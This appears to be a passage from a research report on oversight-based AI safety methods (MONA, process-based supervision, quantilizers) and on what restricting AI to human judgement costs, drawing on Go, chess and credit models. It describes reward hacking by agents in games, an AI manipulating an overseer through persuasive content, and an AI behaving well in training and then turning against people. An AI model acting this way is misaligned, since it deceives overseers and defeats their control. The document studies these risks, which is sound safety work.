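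Suppose ten studies all suggest that the new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If instead the studies mislead exactly when a single shared assumption is false, the probability is 10%. A reviewer could read every study carefully, find nothing wrong, and still be far too confident that the model is safe because they missed the shared assumption.

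Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to make the problem worse. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more studies than people can compare. Training on human approval also leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers could split the assessment into smaller questions that people find easier to judge, but existing methods don't provide a way to recombine answers whose errors are related. One proposal is for an agent to replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative studies, so that people have fewer results to combine.

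Science usually corrects such errors when later results contradict them, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that developers might release a dangerous model before anyone notices the error. Christiano agrees that people must get the first critical attempt right, but he thinks they can learn a lot beforehand from experiments and failures with less dangerous systems.

### Whether looking one step ahead makes an AI safer

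In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued against *myopic*, or short-sighted, training. With ordinary rewards, people only have to recognise a good outcome, and the agent works out which actions led to it, but a myopic agent's overseer has to judge each action in advance. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if its designers had needed to understand the advantages of its moves before training it to make them.

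His other argument is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. Ngo showed that there is always an ordinary reward that would train a far-sighted agent to choose the same actions:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the overseer's approval is 10 for an action and 8 for the best next action, and γ is 0.9. The reward is 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. A far-sighted agent values the action at 2.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 10, which equals the overseer's approval, so it ranks the actions exactly as the overseer does.

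The equivalence holds only if the agent can't interfere with its own training. Where it holds, it shows that myopia alone doesn't prevent long-term planning. If the overseer approves actions for their distant effects, an agent that thinks far ahead will be better at winning approval. But this doesn't make ordinary rewards safe, because a reward that counts boxes in a hole, as in one of the MONA experiments, is very different from one derived from an overseer's approval. The protection comes from using the overseer's forecast in place of the measured result, so it depends on how good the forecast is.

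Rohin Shah, who later helped develop MONA, defended approval on similar grounds. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to go round in circles collecting points. Someone judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Shah thought that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophic plan score best, but that small errors in approval rarely do. Ngo replied that people who watched ordinary training that closely would notice the same bad behaviour.

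Ngo also doubted that an overseer could foresee enough to train a highly capable agent without becoming open to manipulation. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. A detailed prediction would include the propaganda, which might persuade the overseer. A vague prediction would be safer, but Ngo thought it couldn't guide the construction of a rocket, which needs particular nuts and bolts months before assembly. That seems too pessimistic about rockets, because an AI can explain what a bolt is for when it proposes making it. The argument is stronger for strategies the AI can't explain, and the MONA paper accepts that its method would lose many of those.

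Byrnes examined the version of process-based supervision favoured by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Under this version, an AI could think for five hours in ways nobody can follow and then propose a single email. Byrnes thinks the protection comes from two features. The AI has no contact with the outside world while it thinks, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to the current proposal, using an audit that people complete without carrying the proposal out. Training therefore never rewards the AI for actually gaining money or influence in the real world. In 2025 Byrnes added a note that the idea was now also called MONA.

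Byrnes agrees that the restriction solves a narrow problem, in which an AI seizes a little power unnoticed, gets rewarded for it and gradually becomes bolder. It doesn't solve the problem of an AI that behaves well throughout training and then suddenly turns on people. To predict what auditors will approve, an AI has to form expectations about the future, and Byrnes thinks it will probably develop preferences about the future too. As long as acting on those preferences also pleases the auditors, training will reinforce them.

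According to Byrnes, Karnofsky accepts that this could happen but thinks it "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. Karnofsky hopes solving the narrow problem would be substantial progress, and perhaps enough. Byrnes would mostly share Karnofsky's optimism about an AI that learned almost entirely by imitating human writing, because people rarely plot to overthrow humanity. But he doubts such training could produce a powerful enough AI, and long stretches of unreadable thinking would also weaken that reason for optimism.

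After MONA appeared, a researcher in an online discussion questioned whether developers should adopt it yet. The researcher argued that the systems labs will use to speed up safety research probably won't have long-term reward hacks that nobody can see, so unless MONA's drawbacks are tiny, labs should spend their effort on other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible.

Developers could avoid the problems specific to myopic training by training an AI on the results of whole projects and having a person approve each step before the AI takes it. The aeroplane auditor would no longer have to find the one useful question among a million, because training would already favour questions that helped the project. But training would also favour early steps that made the auditor more likely to approve a bad step later, which is the incentive MONA removes. Yudkowsky's objection and the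 generator problem would also remain, because both depend on what the person approving the plan can see.

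## How much playing strength human judgement would cost in Go and chess

Both sides of this argument mostly discuss systems nobody has built, so neither can measure how much performance an AI loses when it is kept within human understanding. Go and chess come closer to allowing that measurement. The rules define winning exactly, so researchers can judge even a move that baffles every expert by the game's result. They can also play two versions of a program against each other thousands of times, and nobody is hurt if one plays badly.

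Elo ratings predict how players will do against each other. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% over many games, counting a draw as half a win. With a lead of 400 points, the expected score is about 91%.

The most direct experiment would be to let experts veto a superhuman program's moves and count how many more games it lost. The best-known comparisons are less direct, because they are between a program that learned from human games or used human concepts and one that did neither, and the programs also differed in other ways.

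### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth row from the edge. Players usually avoid the fifth row that early because a stone there leaves the opponent room to take territory underneath it. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in the right place for AlphaGo to win. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative.

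Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of the move at 1 in 10,000. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, the estimate came from AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that suggests likely moves. This network had first learned from human games, so it was estimating how likely a person was to play there.

AlphaGo played the move anyway because the estimate only affected where its search looked first. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule that its successor used, which was almost the same. At each step, the search explores the move with the highest value of

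Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result the search has found after the move, P is the network's estimate, N is how many times the search has tried the move, and T is how many times it has tried any move. The constant c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1, T is 10,000, and Q is 0 for every move because they all look even. A favourite with P = 0.5 that the search has tried 9,000 times scores about 0.006. An untried move with P = 0.0001 scores 0.01, so the search tries it next. If the results are good, Q rises and the search keeps trying the move. A low estimate therefore delays a strange move but doesn't rule it out.

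A rule that AlphaGo could play only moves that experts immediately found sensible would have excluded Move 37. The commentators' first reaction is better evidence of this than the estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move, because people may approve of moves they would rarely think of. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that Google DeepMind also puts at 1 in 10,000, and it helped him win. A single game can't show how much Move 37 was worth, since AlphaGo won four of the five games and might have won this one with an ordinary move.

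### Learning from people and learning from scratch

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, began with random play and learned only from games against itself. Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same structure to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, mostly between amateurs. They gave both networks the same kind of search and compared them.

The human-trained network chose the same move as a professional 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-trained network after three days of training. But the self-trained player was stronger within its first 24 hours of training. It also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

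Stronger networks did not always agree less with people. A larger self-trained network matched professionals' moves 51.3% of the time after 40 days of training. These figures cover each network's first choice before any search, so they don't measure how often the finished programs would have agreed with a professional.

This comparison probably overestimates how much playing strength an expert's veto would lose. The human-trained network imitated the moves people played, but a good judge can recognise better moves than the ones they would play. The human-trained network also learned from single human moves, while the other learned from a search that examined 1,600 continuations before each move. On the other hand, the human-trained player used a search too, so it could depart from human play when the search found something better, which a strict veto would not have allowed.

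People often cite AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version that had beaten Lee. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit the new training algorithm for most of the program's power, and write that it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But Zero's network also had a different structure. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same self-play games, two structural changes each added about 600 Elo points. A 1,200-point lead predicts a score of 99.9%, so the new structure alone could have produced a result close to 100–0.

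The match against AlphaGo Master is more informative. Master had the same network design, training algorithm and search method as Zero, but it started from human games and used hand-designed descriptions of the position and fast simulated games to help judge who was ahead. Zero won 89–11. In a separate tournament, Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858. Some of that 327-point lead may come from Master's hand-designed parts, so it is only a rough estimate of the rating points lost by starting from human games. Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0, so it was far stronger than they were despite learning from human games first.

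Even AlphaGo Zero played much worse when it didn't search ahead. Playing only its network's first choice, it was rated 3,055, more than 2,100 points lower than with search and slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. If a superhuman program has to look ahead to identify which of its own moves are good, a person who gets only a glance will miss many of them.

### What a readable evaluation cost Stockfish

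Chess offers a test of a different restriction, on how a program evaluates positions. The chess program Stockfish used to score positions with a formula that experts wrote from chess concepts. Someone who knew chess could read the formula and see why one position scored higher than another. In August 2020 the developers added a neural network that calculates scores from basic facts about the board, and these scores have no such explanation.

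Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports two large tests of the program with the network against the program with the formula. In 60,000 very fast games, the version with the network was 92.8 Elo points stronger. It won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63%. In 40,000 games with twice as much time and more processing power, it was 89.5 points stronger.

*Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, however, describes a 600-game tournament run by Chess.com in which the new version, the older Stockfish 11 and another program, Leela Chess Zero, finished almost level. A lead of 90 points should have been easy to see in that many games, so either the conditions of play reduced the advantage or Chess.com tested a weaker network.

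The gap had grown to about 250 points by the time the developers removed the formula in August 2023, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation. With that advantage, the version with the network should score about 81%. But the developers had frozen the formula when they introduced the network, then spent three years improving the network and the rest of the program. A user in TalkChess' *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* found that Stockfish 16 with its network switched off was only 30 to 40 points stronger in fast games than the last version without a network. The 250 points therefore reflect a lot of work that went into the network but not the formula. The earlier figure of about 90 points is a fairer comparison of the two evaluations, although the formula was mature and the network was new.

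By 2023 Stockfish used its classical evaluation formula only in positions where one side was far ahead. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* estimates that this use added about 2 Elo points, although the formula's code made up roughly a quarter of the program.

A faster computer could have made up some of the original loss. In *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (TalkChess, 2020), Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival program Komodo, guessed without measuring it that Stockfish 11 would need three to four times the speed to match Stockfish 12, the first release with the network. If he was right, someone who wanted a readable evaluation in 2020 could have kept the playing strength by using a computer that much faster.

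A readable evaluation doesn't make the moves intuitive. The old Stockfish applied its formula to enormous numbers of positions and was already much better than any human. A person could follow the score of each position and still have no idea why the search chose a move. The Stockfish figures therefore measure how much playing strength a program loses when one part of it is made readable, and are weak evidence of how much it would lose if it were limited to moves people find intuitive.

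| Comparison | Result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained and self-trained Go networks | Self-trained player stronger within 24 hours | Mostly amateur games on one side, search results on the other |
| AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero | Zero won 100–0 | Network structure, worth about 1,200 points, and the training algorithm |
| AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | Zero won 89–11 | Hand-designed inputs and simulated games |
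| Stockfish's formula and network, 2020 | Network 89 to 93 points stronger | Number of positions examined per second |
| Stockfish's formula and network, 2023 | Network about 250 points stronger | Three years of development aimed at the network |

Stockfish typically examines only about half as many positions per second with the network as with the formula. It still plays better with the network, so the Elo gap must understate how much better the network is than the formula at evaluating each position.

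Stockfish has since reintroduced human concepts as inputs to its network. Stockfish 18 added direct information about which pieces are under threat, and the developers reported more accurate evaluations. Stockfish 19 removed the redundant threat information and added information about pairs of pawns. Any chess player would recognise these ideas, but the network learns in training how much each one matters. Experts seem to help more by suggesting inputs than by deciding how the network should evaluate them.

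### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

All these comparisons treat human judgement as fixed. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether strong players could learn new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program trained by playing against itself.

The researchers first had to find concepts to teach. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers, and the researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of those lists. They looked for directions that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from worse lines it had considered. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version, compares the search for new concepts to looking for a needle in a haystack. The researchers kept a concept only if it seemed new compared with human games and a weaker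 version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples.

The researchers then turned the concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters. The players attempted some puzzles on their own, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new ones based on the same concepts. Their scores ranged from 0 to 38% on the first set and from 42 to 58% on the new one.

The first scores show how much a strong player can miss, but they don't measure what share of AlphaZero's moves a grandmaster would veto. The researchers chose positions likely to be unfamiliar, and failing to find a move is different from rejecting it when someone proposes it. Players also sometimes considered the right move and rejected it. These cases are more telling, because an overseer with a veto who made the same judgement would have blocked the better move.

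The improvement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the study had only four players and no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect strange answers and taken odd moves more seriously. A comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines would have helped to separate these effects from real learning. Schut and colleagues didn't test whether the players later used the ideas in their own games.

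Some of what these programs know may be harder to teach. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a chess network that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. The deeper layers might still contain the concepts in a form that is harder to detect. If they don't, an explanation in familiar terms would leave out much of what makes the network strong.

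### How professional Go changed after 2016

Go provides a much larger test of whether people learn. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to judge each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after KataGo's preferred move.

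The quality of professional Go players' decisions hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not already in their records. That move tends to come later as the records grow, but it began to come earlier after superhuman AI appeared.

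New moves also got better. Before superhuman AI, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than familiar moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and new moves by about 1.11, so the gap shrank to roughly 0.09. A reviewer in 2015 therefore had good reason to distrust new moves, at least those a person had thought of, but the same distrust would have been a poor guide to AlphaGo's moves.

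Memorising the programs' moves without understanding them probably helped players in the opening, but it can't explain all of their improvement. Shin and colleagues found that players improved even on the moves that differed from KataGo's choice, which were about 60% of all human moves. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have reached a new sequence by move 21, which makes memorising the right reply practically impossible. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's line.

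The study has no group of professionals who went without AI, so its argument relies heavily on the timing. The long flat period before 2016 makes a coincidence less likely. Using KataGo as the judge is a harder problem, because players who learn to think like KataGo will score higher even where KataGo is wrong.

If the professionals did improve, the amount of playing strength lost to a human veto depends on when the humans learned the game. A professional in 2021 would probably have rejected fewer of AlphaGo's good moves than one in 2015. But people acquired their new intuition by studying programs that were free to play moves nobody would have approved. If DeepMind had restricted AlphaGo to moves that looked sensible in 2015, professionals would have had much less to learn from. In Go, developers can avoid this by letting a program experiment in practice games, where losing does almost no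 harm, and restricting it only in games that matter. Newer programs will also have found ideas that people haven't learned yet.

### Dangers that people could see and programs could not

Human judgement would sometimes make a superhuman Go program stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although amateurs could easily beat the new program.

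The attacker's best strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then gradually surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. Good human players can see the danger and use the strategy themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

The weakness has proved difficult to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried training on examples of the trap, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the ring.

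A program that teaches itself can evidently become extremely strong without learning everything people consider basic. AlphaGo Zero is a milder example. Beginners learn early about *ladders*, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, but Silver and colleagues found that Zero learned them only much later in its training. KataGo did not learn about the ring trap from ordinary self-play, because its opponents there did not punish the mistake often enough.

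So even in Go, human review could prevent some losses as well as block good moves. Whether a full veto would be worthwhile depends on how many opponents know the trick. Suppose a program wins 99% of its ordinary games but only 3% against people who know the trick, and that with a cautious human approving every move it wins 60% against either group. The veto then improves its overall record only if more than about 41% of its opponents know the trick. An expert who stepped in only when a ring was in danger would do much better, but would have to know that KataGo had this weakness. Anyone watching a particular game could have recognised the danger, but KataGo's record was so good that few would have trusted their own judgement over its.

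### Engines built for a weaker partner

The strongest move can also be the wrong choice when someone else has to continue the game. Chess players often follow a program's recommendation and then find they don't know what to do next. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* by pairing strong programs with Maia, a weak program that imitates human players. The version of Maia they used played at around the 20th percentile on the chess site Lichess.

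Researchers used two team versions of chess. In the first, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the partners can't consult each other. In the second, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses which one to move and where. The researchers built three programs for these games, paired each with Maia, and played them against teams of Leela and Maia.

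Tree, one of the three, searches ahead using only Maia's evaluations of moves and positions. Expector calculates how the game is likely to go over the next two turns, allowing for who might make each move. Attuned is a version of Leela trained further in the team games.

All three beat Leela's team in both versions. Expector scored about 66% in the coin-toss game, and Tree scored about 60% in the other. But in ordinary chess against Leela, without partners, Expector scored only 14%, a deficit of about 315 Elo points, and Tree scored 0.5%.

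To see how Expector, the weaker program, could win the coin-toss games, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. Leela's moves lost 1.16 percentage points on average and Expector's lost 1.37, a difference of 0.21 points. But Expector's partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. This difference of 0.84 points in Expector's favor was four times as large as the difference between the programs' own moves.

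Some of Expector's success came from creating positions in which the opposing team's weak player was likely to make mistakes, not just from helping its own partner. It also had an accurate model of the players on both teams, which a program working with real people would lack. Replacing the strong partner with a second copy of Maia did not produce the same success, so a weaker partner was not enough by itself.

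These experiments show that limiting a system to decisions its partner can build on may improve the team's results, even when it makes the system much worse on its own. The gain depends on the partner having to take over. Tree was one of the best teammates in the study, but it would lose almost every game to Leela if it played alone. Nobody approved or rejected moves in these experiments, and the weak partner was a program.

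## Whether a partial restriction keeps most of the performance

Designers can also restrict a system only partly. They can fix a few of the relationships a model may learn, penalise a program for departing from human play, or cap how often it does things people rarely do. MONA's adjustable horizon, which limits how far ahead a system is trained to optimise, is also a partial restriction. The loss in performance depends mainly on whether the system's advantage comes from doing familiar things better or from doing things people almost never do.

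### Simple models that lose nothing

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that there must be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She is mostly writing about *structured data*, meaning tables of variables that people understand, such as age, income or number of arrests. When such data is well prepared, neural networks and other complicated models often predict no better than a short list of rules.

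One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If 1% of the entries in COMPAS surveys are wrong, about 73% of the surveys contain at least one error.

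Rudin's view came from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But because the team could read the simpler models, they found faults in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. Their most accurate final models were simple, so using simple models improved performance in this case.

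Restricted models don't always keep most of the performance. In Blattner and colleagues' tests, the lender's simple model had 18% more squared error than the complex one. Rudin could answer that they compared the models on fixed data, without the rounds of refinement that helped in New York. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) provides some support for her view. On loans from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender, readable models with ten variables performed about as well as an opaque model with roughly 87.

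Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large lead in computer vision and that some important decision might need an opaque model, though she had not come across such a case. Her examples are limited evidence about more capable systems because they are tasks where an unrestricted model has little accuracy to gain. If nobody can predict arrests much better than three rules do, restricting a model to three rules loses little accuracy. The restriction would reduce performance more on a task where an unrestricted system finds something people have missed.

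### What lenders lose by enforcing common sense

A bank can keep a complicated model and require only that it respect a few things lenders believe. A *monotonicity constraint* lets the prediction move in only one direction as a variable rises. For example, the bank can require that a higher income never raises an applicant's predicted risk if everything else stays the same. XGBoost, a program many lenders use, adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and under a constraint it rejects any branch that would break the rule. A particular refusal can still surprise a loan officer, who knows only that a lower income would not have helped the applicant.

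Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, compared XGBoost with and without such constraints on LendingClub loans. Two of the researchers, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, wrote in an IE University article, *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, that the loss of accuracy was "in the second decimal". They don't name the measure, but if it was AUC, a loss of 0.01 would mean that the constrained model wrongly ranked one more pair out of every 100 pairs of a defaulter and a reliable borrower. The two versions relied on largely the same variables.

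The constraints pulled everyone's score towards the average, so the model got worse at spotting exceptionally safe or risky applicants. Predicted risk fell more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid, which probably explains the lost accuracy. Some borrowers who had looked safe, often younger people with higher incomes, now looked riskier. The researchers concluded that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. But a lender that makes its money by finding unusually safe borrowers could lose more than a change in the second decimal place suggests.

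In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) repeated the comparison on five public datasets with three widely used programs. Koklev also tested what happens when the intuition is wrong by forcing XGBoost to follow the opposite of each rule.

| Dataset | Variables constrained | AUC lost | Added squared error | AUC lost with rules reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub loans | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
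| Give Me Some Credit (American borrowers) | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| German consumer credit | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | About 4% |

The constrained models lost almost no performance on the two largest datasets. The Polish companies are the exception, and AUC understates the loss there. On a measure focused on finding the few companies that failed, the constrained models did 14 to 16% worse. Koklev suggests that 41 rules were too many for about 7,000 training examples. The rules may also have been poor, since reversing all of them reduced performance by less than twice as much as following them did. Financial ratios can mislead. For example, a company that is selling off its assets can look more profitable relative to what it still owns.

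The small losses in the other rows are for intuitions that already agreed with the evidence. Koklev constrained a variable only if economic reasoning gave a clear direction, then checked that direction against the training data and left doubtful variables free. An overseer judging a new kind of strategy can't filter their intuitions this way, and the last column shows how much a wrong intuition can reduce performance.

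Even that column measures loss only against past records. Judged against those records, a rule that asthma raises a pneumonia patient's risk would also have looked like a mistake.

### A penalty for departing from human play

Monotonicity constraints need someone to write down each rule. Where nobody can, designers can train a program to imitate people and then penalise the main system for departing from the imitator. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tried this in several games. Their programs look for the mix of moves that maximises

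expected result − λ × D

Here D is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the program's move probabilities are from the imitator's and is zero when the two are identical. The weight λ sets how much the program must gain to justify departing from the imitator. The program imitates people if λ is very large and plays whichever move its search rates highest if λ is zero.

In the version for the board game Diplomacy, the program ends up playing each move with probability proportional to P × exp(V/λ), where P is how often the imitator would play the move and V is the program's estimate of the result. Suppose people play a rare move once in 10,000 times and an ordinary one otherwise, and the program estimates a 60% chance of winning with the rare move and 50% with the ordinary one. With λ = 0.1, the 10-point advantage multiplies the rare move's odds by about 2.7, so the program plays it about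 0.03% of the time. With λ = 0.01, the odds are multiplied by about 22,000, and the program plays it 69% of the time. With λ = 0.005, the program plays it almost always.

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used the same kind of search as AlphaGo Zero, but its first guesses came from human games. This search approximately solves the same problem, and its exploration constant c controls the strength of the penalty. The chess imitators came from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020). They are versions of Maia, each trained on online games between players of similar strength, and they choose moves without looking ahead. The table shows how often each program's first choice matched the move a person played.

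| Penalty | Chess players rated 1100 | Rated 1500 | Rated 1900 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| c = 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| c = 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| c = 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| c = 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| c = 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% |

A program that searched a little predicted human moves more accurately than one that only imitated people, and at some settings it also won more than 90% of its games against the imitator. It probably predicted better because people look ahead too, while the imitator doesn't. That would also explain why search helped most in predicting the best chess players, who presumably look furthest ahead.

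This result is limited because Maia is a weak opponent. The strongest Maia imitates players rated between 1900 and 1999 on Lichess, where the average is about 1525 and one player in ten is above 2000, but it plays hundreds of Elo points worse than the people it copies. Winning 90% of games against it means a lead of about 380 points, which may only bring the program up to the level of those amateurs. Jacob and colleagues didn't test it against people. Their experiment therefore shows that a program can go from below human strength to roughly human strength without becoming less human-like, which is what one would expect if humans are the target. A superhuman program has to depart from human play at some point, and the program they tested was well short of that point.

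Matching people is also different from earning their approval, since even an amateur's blunder counts as human-like.

Diplomacy gives better evidence that a mild penalty can leave performance largely intact. Seven players compete for territory, and each has to anticipate what the others will do, so knowing how people usually play helps. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty and predicted human moves better. In a separate tournament against a mixture of programs, it averaged 32.9% of the points, compared with 31.3% for the best program without a penalty, a gap small enough to be due to chance. As with the chess engines built for a weaker partner, staying close to human habits can improve results when the other players share those habits.

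### Capping how often a system does something strange

A large enough apparent gain outweighs a penalty of this kind. This does little harm in Go, because no move can win more than 100% of the time. But suppose that in another task, a faulty reward makes a disastrous action look 2 units better than the ordinary one. Even with λ = 0.1, the system would choose the disastrous action about 48,000 times as often as the ordinary one, although people would choose the disastrous action only once in 10,000 times.

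Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter limit, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected measured reward, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it behaves like a person on their best tenth of occasions, as measured by the reward. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

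The guarantee follows from one line of arithmetic. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution can multiply the probability of a surviving action by at most 1/q. If people take an action with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. Suppose action a does harm h(a) that the reward doesn't measure, and h(a) is never negative. Adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of ordinary human-like behaviour) / q

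This holds no matter how wrong the reward is, and nobody has to know which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy can score higher on the measured reward under the same limit on harm.

Suppose the best move is one that people play once in 10,000 times, the figure Google DeepMind gives for Move 37. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer can play it at most 0.0001/0.01 = 1% of the time. For the quantilizer to play it every time, the designers would have to set q to 0.0001 or less, and the guarantee would then allow 10,000 times the harm of ordinary human behaviour.

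The next table adds invented numbers to show how a designer might choose q. The assumptions are that human-like behaviour does 0.01 units of unmeasured harm on average, and that the measured reward rises as q falls, but more and more slowly.

| q | Most often it can play the rare move | Measured reward | Most harm the guarantee allows | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
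| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 2.0 | 100 | −98 |

A designer who wanted the best guarantee would choose q = 0.1 here and keep half of the possible improvement over human behaviour. These are worst cases, so the real harm could be much smaller, but the designer still gives up the rare move almost entirely, because the guarantee has to cover it in the same way as any other action that people almost never take.

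A quantilizer loses much less performance when the best action is one that people commonly take. If people already choose that action at least one time in 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can choose it every time. A hospital system would lose very little if its whole advantage was that it never forgot a standard test, but it would lose nearly all of its advantage if that came from a treatment no doctor would consider.

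### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that the unmeasured part of an action's value can only be a loss. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that hidden benefits weaken the guarantee, because they can offset hidden harms in the average. Suppose 99% of what people do has a hidden benefit of 1 unit and the other 1% has a hidden loss of 99. The hidden effects of human behaviour then average to zero. But if the harmful 1% also has the highest measured reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always chooses from that 1% and causes a hidden loss of 99 units each time.

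If hidden losses have a limit and hidden benefits don't, either plain imitation or plain maximising gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither has a limit, only plain imitation gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that neither has a limit for a fully general, autonomous system, because even ordinary actions can have enormous distant effects, good or bad. For narrower tasks, the paper leaves open whether Taylor's assumption holds.

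A quantilizer's safety also depends on the accuracy of its base distribution. If a model of human behaviour gives a dangerous action a probability of one in 10,000 when people actually take it once in a million times, the quantilizer can take it 100 times as often as the designers intended. Errors of that size are hard to rule out for rare actions, because a record of a few thousand decisions will usually contain no examples of an action people take once in a million times.

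Carey tested the method on three computer games in which the measured reward differed from the real aim. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, so an ordinary RL agent leaned over and fell. In another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from recorded human games and beat the ordinary agents at the real aim in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

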